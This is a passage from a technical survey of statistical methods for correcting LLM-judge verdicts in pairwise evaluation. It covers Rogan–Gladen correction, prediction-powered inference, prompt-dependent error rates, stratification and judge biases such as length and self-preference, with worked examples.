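The same calculation can be used to decide whether to make a second call in the reverse order. The earlier judge, with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.65 in the two orders, has a signal factor of 0.50 with one call or two. For two closely matched systems and no reference draws, this judge needs 1/0.25 = 4 times as many pairs as a perfect judge if it makes a single call per pair in random order. With two calls whose errors are independent, it needs 0.605/0.25 = 2.4 times as many pairs, which takes 4.8 times as many calls. An evaluator with plenty of prompts should therefore use the second call on a new prompt, while one with few prompts gets more precision from each pair by using both orders.

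### Tests on human votes

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on votes from Chatbot Arena. They paired responses from each of six older models with responses from randomly selected opponents and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the pairs. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the pairs for calibration and the other 90% to estimate the model's win rate. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

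Intervals this wide can make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues also counted how often each method put all six models in the same order as the human votes:

| Judge | Raw verdicts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of pairs for calibration | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already mostly right, so with a small calibration set the correction mainly added noise. Two of the models, Alpaca-13B and FastChat-T5-3B, had human win rates of 35.8% and 30.0%, a gap much smaller than the typical interval. Using more pairs for calibration improved the corrected ranking but probably hurt the raw one, because fewer pairs were left to estimate the win rates.

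Chen and colleagues ran a harder test with newer models. They compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 human votes, and a random 10% of them (41 to 49 votes) served as the calibration set. In one such sample, q₀ + q₁ ranged from 1.14 to 1.46. For GPT-4o-mini on the Qwen comparison, J was 0.14, about one standard error from zero.

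Over 1,000 random splits, the nominal 90% Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide on average. They always contained the true win rate because they covered nearly every possible value. Intervals from the raw verdicts were far too narrow and in several cases never contained the true win rate. Three other methods gave intervals of 27 to 30 points with coverage close to 90%. One was the joint maximum-likelihood fit of the win rate and the error rates, and the other two don't need a channel model.

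### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human verdicts and uses the judge to adjust for luck in which pairs the humans happened to label. Let H be the human net preference on the labelled pairs, D_cal the judge's net preference on the same pairs, and D its net preference on the unlabelled ones. The estimate is

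H + λ(D − D_cal).

The original method sets the weight λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance.

Suppose humans put A ahead by 12 points on 500 labelled pairs, and the judge puts A ahead by 8 points on the same pairs and by 5.8 on 2,000 unlabelled pairs. The judge's lead for A is 2.2 points smaller on the unlabelled pairs, so the labelled sample probably favoured A somewhat. With λ = 1, the estimate is 12 − 2.2 = 9.8 points. With λ = 0.53, the best weight for the judge in the worked example, it is 12 − 0.53 × 2.2 ≈ 10.8 points.

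This method needs no confusion matrix. If the labelled pairs are a random sample of all the comparisons, D and D_cal have the same expected value whatever mistakes the judge makes, so their difference doesn't bias the estimate. This holds even if the judge is reliable on summaries and useless on proofs, or favours A throughout, although a bad judge does make the estimate less precise.

As the judge gets worse, the best λ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the one from human labels alone. Dividing by the signal factor instead corresponds to λ = 1/s, which is 1.72 in the example and grows without limit as the judge gets worse. Fiedler proves the equivalent result for two verdicts, that setting λ = 1/J turns the prediction-powered estimate into the Rogan–Gladen one.

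Fiedler also compared the two methods on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using separate calibration labels for each model. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points with Rogan–Gladen and from +9 to +20 with PPI++. The PPI++ estimate of 14.2 points had the right sign but was too large, and its interval excluded the true value. A different judge gave nearly the same PPI++ estimate, 13.3 points, so the error probably came mostly from the calibration labels.

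*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested prediction-powered intervals on simulated and real data and found coverage close to or above the intended level. One of the real datasets contains 4,000 conference papers with an automated reviewer's verdicts. The reviewer accepted 50% of the papers while the conference accepted 28%, and their decisions had a correlation of only 0.11. The interval is still valid with a judge this weak, but it is barely narrower than one computed from the human labels alone.

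Chen and colleagues derive an efficient estimator, meaning one with the smallest large-sample variance possible without further assumptions. It uses the calibration set to estimate the average human verdict for each judge verdict, replaces every judge verdict with that average, and then corrects the remaining error using the labelled pairs. For example, if humans agree with 70% of a judge's votes for A, each of those votes counts as 0.7 of a win. When there are only two possible verdicts, this estimator, PPI++ and the joint maximum-likelihood fit are equally precise in large samples. The original prediction-powered method is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the efficient estimator.

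With three verdicts, PPI++ can be less precise than the efficient estimator because it treats a draw as exactly halfway between a win and a loss. In the worked example, the average human verdict is 0.72 when the judge declares a win, 0.08 when it declares a draw and −0.61 when it declares a loss. These values are almost evenly spaced, so the efficient estimator would be barely more precise.

### What is a judge verdict worth?

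The squared correlation between human and judge verdicts, ρ², measures how useful a judge is for both kinds of method. For the judge in the worked example, ρ² is 0.39, which is also the ratio of 342 to 885.

Shen and colleagues derive formulas for a two-verdict judge that show how much depends on knowing the error rates. If they are known exactly, n human labels and N judge verdicts are worth

n + ρ²N

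human labels. With 500 human labels, 2,000 judge verdicts and ρ² = 0.39, that is about 1,270. More judge verdicts always help, and enough of them could replace the humans entirely. If the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from the same human labels, the total is worth only

n / (1 − ρ²N/(n + N)),

or about 720 labels. Even with unlimited judge verdicts it could not exceed 500/0.61, or about 815.

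Side symmetry is valuable because it comes close to the case with known rates. It leaves only the signal factor to estimate, and for close systems a mistake in the signal factor hardly matters. The table applies each method to the worked example, with 500 human labels on a random sample of the comparisons and 2,000 further judge verdicts:

| Method | Assumes a channel? | 95% interval for the lead |
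|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | no | ±8.3 points |
| Inverting the full matrix | yes | ±12.4 |
| Dividing by the signal factor | yes, side-symmetric | ±6.7 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | no | ±8.0 |
| PPI++ | no | ±6.9 |
| Signal factor combined with the human result | yes, side-symmetric | ±5.2 |

Inverting the full matrix is less precise than ignoring the judge, because it uses the human labels only to estimate error rates and discards the direct evidence they provide about the two systems. PPI++ does nearly as well as the signal factor without assuming a channel or side symmetry. Combining the signal factor with the human result works best, but the combined estimate is trustworthy only if the judge is side-symmetric. The earlier symmetry test showed that 500 labels are too few to establish this.

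Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses, it must be right more than about 85% of the time. The true win rate must also not be too extreme; at 90% accuracy, it must lie between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons with Alpaca-13B in Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met it when judging GPT-4.

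That threshold applies only to Rogan–Gladen. In large samples, PPI++ is never less precise than human labels alone, although a weak judge may add very little precision. For the 41 to 49 human votes in the tests by Chen and colleagues, the usual formula gives 90% intervals about 23 to 26 points wide without a judge. The better methods' intervals were no narrower, at 27 to 30 points, so their judges seem to have added almost nothing.

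### How many human labels do evaluators save?

*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) measured the saving in human labels for pairwise win rates, counting a draw as half a win. Its method, control variates, uses the same formula as PPI++. With enough judge verdicts, the method needs only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the human labels for the same precision. It therefore saves a fraction ρ² of them, which would be 39% for the judge in the worked example.

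The savings with real judges were smaller. On Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 saved 12.2% of the human labels on average, and so did ArmoRM-8B, a much smaller model trained to score responses. Skywork-8B, another small scoring model, saved 8.3% as released and 24.8% after the researchers fine-tuned it on human votes, excluding all votes on the model being tested. Zhou and colleagues checked the prediction by repeatedly drawing samples of votes, and the actual reduction in error matched ρ² almost perfectly. An evaluator can therefore estimate the saving from a small pilot sample before paying for the rest of the labels.

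Deriu and colleagues had earlier found that text metrics slightly reduced the number of human ratings needed. On their own, the metrics matched the human conclusion on only about half of the system pairs. The researchers combined the metrics with batches of human ratings in their Bayesian fit, and stopped rating each pair once the difference was significant. The combined method never reversed a human preference. It agreed with the full human evaluation on about 90% of pairs for chatbots and summaries, and 65% for translation. In nearly all the disagreements, the combined method found a difference that the full human evaluation had not found significant, and some of these differences may have been real.

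On average, the combined method needed about 40% of the human ratings in the full evaluation. The same stopping rule without a metric needed 43%, so most of the reduction came from stopping early on easy pairs. The metrics helped most with chatbots, where they reduced the share from 59% to between 49% and 53%. For translation they saved at most one percentage point. Deriu and colleagues attribute the small gains to the quality of the metrics. Their method also estimates a new confusion matrix for each pair of systems, so the limit set by ρ² should apply to it.

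### When the labelled pairs are not a random sample

A prediction-powered estimate can be biased if the labelled pairs differ from the rest. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, set the true win rate to 50% on the unlabelled pairs, and varied it from 25% to 75% on the labelled pairs. With λ = 1, the prediction-powered estimate is off by 0.4 times the difference between the two win rates, so it ranges from 40% to 60%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased because it uses the labelled pairs only to estimate the judge's error rates, which were the same in both sets.

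The channel correction therefore suits evaluators who can't label a random sample of the new comparisons, or who want to reuse old labels for new systems. But it assumes that the error rates stay the same. The simulation held them fixed, but they may change in real data. If A's wins in the calibration set came mostly from easy prompts and its wins in the new comparisons come from hard ones, the fitted rates may no longer apply, and the corrected win rate can be wrong however many comparisons the judge makes. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes extensions that allow some departures from simple random sampling. For example, the evaluator can label more of the pairs on which the judge is uncertain, as long as the calculation accounts for each pair's chance of selection.

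## Are a judge's errors independent of the prompt?

A judge may be reliable on geography questions and unreliable on proofs, but the noisy-channel model gives it the same error rates on both. If x is the prompt, c the judge's verdict and c′ the reference verdict, the model assumes that

Pr(c | c′, x) = μ(c, c′) for every x.

Deriu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their definition that there are "no dependencies on the 'difficulty' of the input". They add in their limitations section that difficulty could help to tell systems apart, because two translation systems that look equal on easy sentences may differ on hard ones. Chen and colleagues list error rates that vary with the input as a key direction for future work.

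A judge at temperature 0 usually repeats its verdict, so on any single pair it is either right or wrong. The assumption that its errors are independent of the prompt is therefore about groups of prompts. If an evaluator sorts the prompts by subject, length or anything else that doesn't involve the judge's verdicts, every group should show the same error rates, apart from sampling error. Deriu and colleagues' definition also requires the errors to be independent of the responses, so a judge must recognise a narrow win as often as a wide one.

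### Sampling and wording are separate matters

Drawing prompts at random does not make the errors prompt-independent. An evaluator could randomly mix maths and history questions, and the judge could still make twice as many errors on the maths. With one pair per prompt, the calibration counts would look exactly like those of a judge that had those average error rates on every prompt. The evaluator therefore can't detect the problem from the confusion matrix alone and has to split the pairs by some feature. Conversely, a judge with constant error rates produces dependent data if the evaluator collects several comparisons on each prompt.

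Sensitivity to the wording of the judge instruction is a separate issue, although some papers call that instruction the "prompt". Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*. They gave Qwen3.6-27B 40 pairs under 48 versions of the instruction, in both presentation orders, and separated the effect of wording from the effects of order and repeated calls. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, but their measure of disagreement due to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. An evaluator can remove this variation by fixing the instruction, but the judge may still be better at some tasks than at others.

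### How prompt-dependent errors distort a lead

Let δ(x) be A's true lead on prompt x, and s(x) the judge's signal factor there. Suppose the judge is side-symmetric on every prompt. Its expected net preference on prompt x is then s(x)δ(x), and averaging over prompts gives

observed lead = mean of s × mean of δ + Cov(s, δ).

The covariance measures whether the judge is more reliable on the prompts where A does well. If it is zero, the expected lead shrinks by the average signal factor, as it would under the simple model. Differences in difficulty between prompts therefore don't change the expected lead unless they are related to which system is ahead.

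When they are related, the judge can put the wrong system first:

| Prompts | Share | A's true lead | Signal factor | Observed lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to judge | 50% | +0.10 | 0.9 | +0.09 |
| Hard to judge | 50% | −0.20 | 0.2 | −0.04 |
| All | 100% | −0.05 | 0.55 | +0.025 |

The product of the two means is 0.55 × (−0.05) = −0.0275. Adding the covariance, 0.35 × 0.15 = 0.0525, gives +0.025, so A appears to lead by 2.5 points when it truly trails by 5. More comparisons would only increase confidence in the wrong result. Dividing by the average signal factor of 0.55 increases the error, because it raises A's apparent lead to 4.5 points.

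The covariance matters most when the systems are close, because then the other term is small. If A trailed by only 10 points on the hard prompts, the systems would be equal overall, but A would appear 3.5 points ahead.

### When average error rates are enough

A full confusion matrix can still correct this example. Suppose there are no draws, in the reference or from the judge. A is then better on 47.5% of the pairs, and the judge is right on 80.3% of those. B is better on the other 52.5%, and the judge is right on 75% of those. The observed win rate is 51.25%, so the Rogan–Gladen formula gives

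(0.5125 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.803 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.475,

which is the true win rate.

The correction works because each matrix entry is an average over the prompts with that reference verdict, and the judge's expected shares of wins, draws and losses depend only on those averages. Lee and colleagues therefore assume less than Deriu and colleagues, because they require the judge's error rates to be the same in the calibration and test sets, but not on every prompt.

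The side-symmetric model does not hold when results are averaged over prompts. In the example, the judge treats A and B identically on each prompt, but its average signal factor is 0.61 when A is better and 0.50 when B is better, because a larger share of A's wins than of B's comes from prompts that are easy to judge. An evaluator who found this difference in a calibration set might wrongly conclude that the judge favours A's style.

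Correcting with the full matrix also fails if the mix of prompts changes. Suppose we compare the same two systems on a new set with 80% easy prompts. A's true lead is now 4 points and the judge's verdicts give 6.4, but correcting with the old matrix gives 2.1.

The correction is therefore of limited use even where it remains valid. To measure the matrix on the same two systems and the same mix of prompts, the evaluator needs human labels, and in the earlier comparison of methods, those labels alone gave a more precise estimate of the lead than inverting the matrix did. The noisy-channel model was attractive mainly because one set of error rates could serve many evaluations, and prompt-dependent errors undermine that reuse.

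### How much does reliability vary?

Fiedler measured the same judges on two subjects from MMLU-Pro. The judges marked single answers as correct or incorrect, and the table gives Youden's J, the counterpart of the signal factor for such verdicts:

| Judge | Answers from | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 12B | 0.40 | 0.09 |
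| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.38 |

J is lower for biology in every row. With both judges, the 95% intervals for the two subjects overlap for Qwen's answers but not for Gemma's. The subject only partly explains the drop, which also depends on which model wrote the answers. Still, if an evaluator corrected biology results using Gemma 4 31B's error rates on maths, a real change in Gemma 3 12B's accuracy would appear at only 28% of its true size.

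In pairwise evaluation, the clearest evidence is that a judge makes more errors when the two responses are closer in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly, and its accuracy rose steadily from 66.3% where the gap in reference scores was small to 94.1% where it was large. If we ignore its few ties, these accuracies correspond to signal factors of about 0.33 and 0.88.

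A range this wide can hide a real lead. Suppose half of the pairs have small gaps and half have large ones. If A is 2.4 points ahead on the large-gap pairs and 6.4 points behind on the small-gap pairs, A trails by 2 points overall but appears level.

The distortion would be much larger if A won only by wide margins and lost only by narrow ones. With 45% wins and 55% losses, A would actually trail by 10 points but appear to lead by about 22. An evaluator who wants wide wins to count for more is estimating something other than the net preference, with weights set by the judge's errors rather than chosen deliberately.

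The same study shows that easy pairs can inflate a judge's measured accuracy. When GPT-5 scored responses separately, it agreed with the reference on 67.6% of the untied pairs of similar responses. It agreed on 98.2% when one response came from a model told to be unhelpful, and on 88.2% in the full mixture. An evaluator who used the mixture's signal factor to correct results on similar responses would divide the observed lead by 0.76 instead of 0.35 and report less than half of the true lead, even before accounting for the many tied scores.

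In the study, 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, partly because some prompts led to poor responses from every system. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels that variation, but it doesn't cancel changes in the judge's error rate from prompt to prompt.

### Close pairs and far pairs

*Pair Difficulty Matters* simulates judges whose errors fall on different pairs. It gives each item a strength and draws the human verdicts from a Bradley–Terry model. All the judges match the human verdict exactly 60% of the time, but some spread their disagreements evenly, while others concentrate them on pairs with a large difference in strength. The second group recovers the human ranking much less well.

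Under the model, if two items differ by Δ in log-strength, the stronger one wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), and the log-probabilities of the two verdicts differ by Δ. At Δ = 0.1, the stronger item wins 52.5% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is hardly surprising. At Δ = 3, the stronger item wins 95.3% of the time, so that verdict is strong evidence against the correct order.

The paper then tested six judges on two sets of 200 texts. The CLEAR texts are school reading passages that teachers had compared for readability, and the ASAP 2.0 texts are student essays that raters had scored from 1 to 6. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how often four of the judges picked the same text both times, for the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap in human ratings and the quarter with the largest:

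| Judge | CLEAR, close | CLEAR, far | ASAP 2.0, close | ASAP 2.0, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 78% | 95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 53% |

If an evaluator records a draw whenever the judge contradicts itself, GPT-5.4-mini's draw rate on CLEAR is 34% for close pairs and 4% for far pairs, so a single value of d cannot describe both. A judge's consistency on far pairs also predicted how well it reproduced the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over the 12 combinations of judge and dataset. For close pairs, the correlation was only 0.25.

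These results are better evidence about pairs than about prompts, because all the ASAP essays answered the same assignment, so the assignment can't explain the differences. Some prompts probably produce wider quality gaps than others, and if so, the gap affects an evaluation across many prompts. A question that is hard for the systems may separate a good response from a bad one and make the judge's task easy, but if both systems fail completely, the gap is small.

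The paper's conclusion that errors on close pairs do little harm holds for ranking many items of very different quality. When two closely matched systems are compared, most of the pairs may be close, so errors on them can decide the result. The paper notes that close pairs will matter more for leaderboards of similar models.

### Errors that many judges share

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tried to predict which pairs a panel of judges would get wrong. They fitted a model to the judges' stated probabilities, then gave each pair a risk score without using reference verdicts. The score rises when the panel is uncertain, when a judge's confidence doesn't match what the other judges' answers predict, and when changing the presentation order or the judge instruction shifts the verdict. They compared the panel's majority verdict with the reference only after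 scoring the pairs.

The error rates below are averages over five random splits of the data. Those for the riskier half follow from the other two columns:

| Benchmark | Judges | All items | Less risky half | Riskier half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34.3% | 19.5% | 49% |
| MMLU | 17 | 23.0% | 6.2% | 40% |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19.4% | 7.9% | 31% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37.1% | 23.8% | 50% |

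On Chatbot Arena, the panel's signal factor was about 0.61 on one half of the items and 0.02 on the other, so a single factor of 0.31 is inaccurate for both halves.

Part of this contrast would appear even if every item were equally difficult, because a close vote raises the risk score and a 9–8 vote is more likely to be wrong than a 17–0 vote. But equally difficult items and independent errors can't easily explain the overall error rate. If 17 equally accurate judges made independent errors, each would have to be right on only about 55% of items for the majority to be wrong 34% of the time.

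Other studies confirm that judges tend to fail on the same items. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised decision model was confidently wrong on 84 items, and the median answer of three LLM judges matched its wrong answer on 73 of them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that calculations assuming independent errors mispredicted the accuracy of juries of judges, and that mixing model families did not by itself make the errors independent.

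Shared errors can come from difficult items, biases common to the judges, or wrong reference verdicts. The last explanation is plausible for Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users cast the votes. It is less convincing for MMLU, where the error rate still rose from 6% to 40% even though the questions have answer keys.

In some data, judges match the reference less often when it is ambiguous. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had judges classify answers as accurate or not. With the basic judge instruction, they matched the reference on 98.1% of items where people were in near agreement and 61.8% of ambiguous ones. Ambiguous items have very little weight in the overall accuracy of 96.6%. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, the same judges would score about 80%.

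### Separate rates for different groups

The most direct remedy is to divide the prompts into strata, which are groups with roughly constant error rates, and correct each stratum separately. If stratum k contains a share wₖ of the prompts and has an observed lead Dₖ and signal factor sₖ, then

corrected lead = Σ wₖ Dₖ / sₖ.

In the reversal example this gives 0.5 × 0.09/0.9 − 0.5 × 0.04/0.2 = −0.05, the true lead.

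Dividing by 0.2 makes the estimate less precise, because it multiplies the random error on the hard prompts by five. Even if the evaluator knew the signal factors exactly, they would need about 20,000 comparisons for a 95% interval that just excludes zero, compared with about 1,500 with a perfect judge. On the hard half, one human label gives about as much information as 25 judge verdicts, so an evaluator with a budget for labels should spend much of it on those prompts.

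Stratifying removes only the covariance between groups, so the strata also have to separate the prompts well. Suppose the evaluator sorts easy and hard prompts correctly 80% of the time and measures the average signal factor in each resulting group. The corrected lead is then +2.2 points, which still has the wrong sign, since the true lead is −5. With 90% correct sorting, the corrected lead is −0.4 points.

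A useful stratum must be identifiable on pairs without human labels, so it can't be based on the true quality gap. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the error rates depend on features such as response length or style. Shen and colleagues sort the items by the judge's confidence, divide them into groups of equal size, and fit a separate failure rate and separate error rates in each group. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) includes a condition in which the judge also rates each item's difficulty from 1 to 5, and uses that rating as an additional variable.

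People and LLM judges often struggle with different items, so human disagreement is an unreliable measure of how difficult an item is for a judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared 17 open-weight judges with human raters on 1,600 news summaries, each rated on four criteria. They fitted a model that allows for the quality of the summary and the strictness of each rater and criterion, then called a rating task hard if the ratings were far from the model's predictions.

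Human and LLM hardness had a correlation of only 0.145. With only expert raters and judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation for summary quality rose to 0.69, but for hardness it was still only 0.09. Judges had particular trouble with factual consistency, where the study's definition classed 74.7% of ratings as hard for the judges and 50.8% as hard for the people. Coherence was hard for the people more often (57.3%) than for the judges (34.8%). These are ratings of single summaries, and the hardness measure also picks up other failures of the model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to pairwise verdicts.

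Features of the article and summary, such as length and wording, partly predicted which tasks would be easy for people but hard for judges. This is encouraging for stratification, though the reversal example shows that partial prediction may not be enough.

Stratifying also leaves fewer calibration pairs for each estimate. The standard error of the earlier judge's signal factor was 0.035 with 400 decided pairs, and it would be about 0.07 in each of four equal strata. A difference as large as the one between GPT-5's small-gap and large-gap pairs could still usually be detected with 40 decided pairs in each group. But finding no significant difference between groups that small would be only weak evidence against a moderate one.

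### Difficulty as a number for each pair

Instead of a few groups, a model can give each pair its own difficulty. The best-known example is GLAD, a 2009 model for combining labels from several annotators. As *AGORA* notes, it replaces the confusion matrix with an ability for each annotator and a difficulty for each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula

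Pr(judge m is right on item i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₘβᵢ)),

where αₘ is the judge's ability. The paper calls βᵢ the item's difficulty, although a larger positive value makes the item easier for a competent judge. For a judge that always picks a winner, the signal factor on item i is tanh(αₘβᵢ/2).

If we set GPT-5's ability to 1, its accuracies on small and large gaps correspond to β of about 0.68 and 2.77. A judge with half that ability would be right on 58% of the small-gap pairs and 80% of the large-gap pairs. Unlike a confusion matrix, the model can therefore predict how a weaker judge's accuracy changes with difficulty.

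*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends GLAD when items vary substantially in difficulty and the evaluator wants to know which ones cause disagreement. But in pairwise evaluation, GLAD needs several verdicts on each pair, because one verdict isn't enough to estimate both the correct answer and the pair's difficulty. It also can't represent a pair on which most judges share the same error, because as long as α and β are positive, it assumes every judge is right more than half the time on every item. Under GLAD, agreement among the three LLM judges that repeated 73 of 84 errors would count as good evidence for the wrong answers.

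An evaluator with one judge and a calibration set can use a smoother version of strata by predicting the signal factor s(x) from features of the prompt and responses, then dividing each verdict by the prediction. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a win contributes 1.11 on a pair with s(x) = 0.9 and 5 on a pair with s(x) = 0.2. The average of these contributions is the corrected lead if the predictions are right and the judge is side-symmetric given those features. A few pairs with very low predicted factors can dominate the average, so this version has the same precision problem as strata.

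### Resampling whole prompts

Evaluators often collect several comparisons per prompt, for example by sampling several responses from each system. Verdicts on the same prompt tend to be similar, because one system may be better at that task and the judge may repeat the same mistake. Treating these verdicts as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

If each prompt has m comparisons and the correlation between two verdicts on the same prompt is ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

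1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 200 prompts, ten comparisons on each and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the 2,000 comparisons give as much information as about 714 independent ones. If the two systems are close and there are no draws, the 95% interval widens from ±4.4 to ±7.3 points.

A cluster bootstrap accounts for this without an estimate of ρ. The evaluator draws 200 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the comparisons for each drawn prompt, and recalculates the lead. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* repeats such a procedure 1,000 times to get its 95% intervals. If the calibration pairs share prompts with the other comparisons, the evaluator has to draw both together and refit the error rates each time. Fiedler similarly resamples paired items when comparing two models, and draws the calibration and test items separately when these are separate sets. *Quantifying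 and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* avoids the problem by using at most one response per question.

Resampling whole prompts gives a valid interval for whatever the method estimates, but it doesn't change the estimate. In the reversal example, the bootstrap interval for the raw lead would narrow around +2.5 points as the number of prompts grew, even though A's true lead is −5.

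## Do error rates measured on one pair of systems hold for another?

An evaluator can reuse a judge's error rates for new systems only if the rates stay the same across pairs of systems, and much of the recent evidence suggests that they don't.

### Why a judge may favour one system

Differences in answer length are one reason that error rates measured on one pair of systems may not hold for another. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight open-weight judges score responses from Chatbot Arena on six criteria. When a judge's own scores for two responses were nearly level, it preferred the longer one 55% (the Qwen judges) to 81% (Gemma4-E4B) of the time. If system A writes longer answers than system B, a judge like Gemma4-E4B will probably make more errors in A's favour, unless people like the longer answers just as much. Against a system whose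 answers are as long as A's, A loses this advantage, so the same judge would have a different confusion matrix.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of its four judges but not in the fourth, Skywork, and warns that a judge's overall accuracy can hide such differences.

A judge may also favour its own outputs, though this is hard to establish. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that a strong model that picks its own response may simply have written the better one. It compares judgements across several reference models to separate the two explanations, and reports that several leading models distinguish quality well but still show pronounced self-preference.

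By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference under blind evaluation when judges scored selections instead of generated text, so that writing style could not influence the score. Much of the self-preference in ordinary text may therefore come from style. Among selections of matched quality, labelling one as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whatever the true source. Pairwise evaluations normally hide the author, so this label effect should matter only if a response reveals its author.

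A judge's bias toward models from its own family can be small. Kargi and Salinas compared each judge's scores with the median of the other judges' scores and found that this bias ranged from −0.07 to +0.29 points on a ten-point scale. The scores of two responses differed by 1.3 to 2.1 points on average.

As discussed earlier, the rates can also differ if a strong system's wins are easier to recognise than its losses, or if one system wins mostly on prompts that are easy to judge.

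### A false lead between equal systems

Let s_A be the judge's signal factor when A gave the better response, and s_B the signal factor when B did. Let g be the probability that the judge picks A in a true draw, minus the probability that it picks B. Then

observed net preference = s_A p₊ − s_B p₋ + g p₀.

Writing s̄ for the average of s_A and s_B, we can rearrange this as

s̄(p₊ − p₋) + ½(s_A − s_B)(p₊ + p₋) + g p₀.

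The first term is the true lead, shrunk as before. The other two remain even when the systems are equally good.

In the 500-pair calibration set, the signal factor was 0.627 when A was better and 0.522 when B was. Suppose A and B each truly win 45% of comparisons and draw the other 10%, and the judge splits its errors on draws evenly. The observed net preference is

0.627 × 0.45 − 0.522 × 0.45 ≈ 0.047.

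A appears to lead by 4.7 points. With about 1,330 comparisons, a 95% interval around that value would exclude zero. Dividing by the pooled signal factor of 0.58 raises the false lead to about 8 points. B would need a true lead of about 8 points to appear level with A.

The test on this calibration set did not reject symmetry, but the 95% interval for s_A − s_B allows a false lead from 1 point in B's favour to 11 points in A's. The false lead has a standard error of about 3 points, compared with 2 points of sampling error from 2,000 new comparisons. An evaluator who treats the judge as exactly symmetric because of this test result therefore leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

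### The Favi-Score

The Favi-Score of von Däniken and colleagues is the average change in A's wins minus losses per error. If C(m, n) is the number of pairs with human verdict m and automatic verdict n, W(m, n) the weight of such an error (±1 if it involves a draw, ±2 if it is a reversal, positive if it favours A) and E the total number of errors, then

Φ = Σ W(m, n) C(m, n) / E.

The score runs from −2, when every error is a reversal in B's favour, to +2, when every error is a reversal in A's favour. Here are the counts for the calibration set, with weights in brackets and the 40 errors on draws split evenly:

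| | Judge: A | Judge: draw | Judge: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: A | 160 | 38 (−1) | 22 (−2) |
| Human: draw | 20 (+1) | 60 | 20 (−1) |
| Human: B | 26 (+2) | 34 (+1) | 120 |

Errors against A sum to −82 on pairs where A was better, errors in A's favour sum to +86 on pairs where B was better, and the errors on draws cancel. The total is +4 over 160 errors, so Φ = 0.025. This total matches the change in A's lead, from 40 pairs in the human verdicts to 44 in the judge's.

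This score is close to zero even though the judge favours A, because A truly leads in the calibration set. Ordinary shrinkage should have reduced that lead from 40 pairs to about 23, but the judge's bias towards A offset that reduction. With the same error rates, which produced the 4.7-point false lead, the judge would score about 0.15 on two equal systems.

The Favi-Score measures how much the errors changed one result, and it cannot be carried over to other systems. Von Däniken and colleagues caution that comparing scores between system pairs requires assuming that the human ratings are consistent. The difference s_A − s_B is more useful for predicting a false lead.

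The score is still a good diagnostic when one system has many opponents. In a comparison of nine translation systems, the metric COMET-22 had a negative Favi-Score for one of the human reference translations against every opponent. It also strongly disfavoured M2M100, but the rankings don't show this because M2M100 came last in both the human and COMET-22 rankings.

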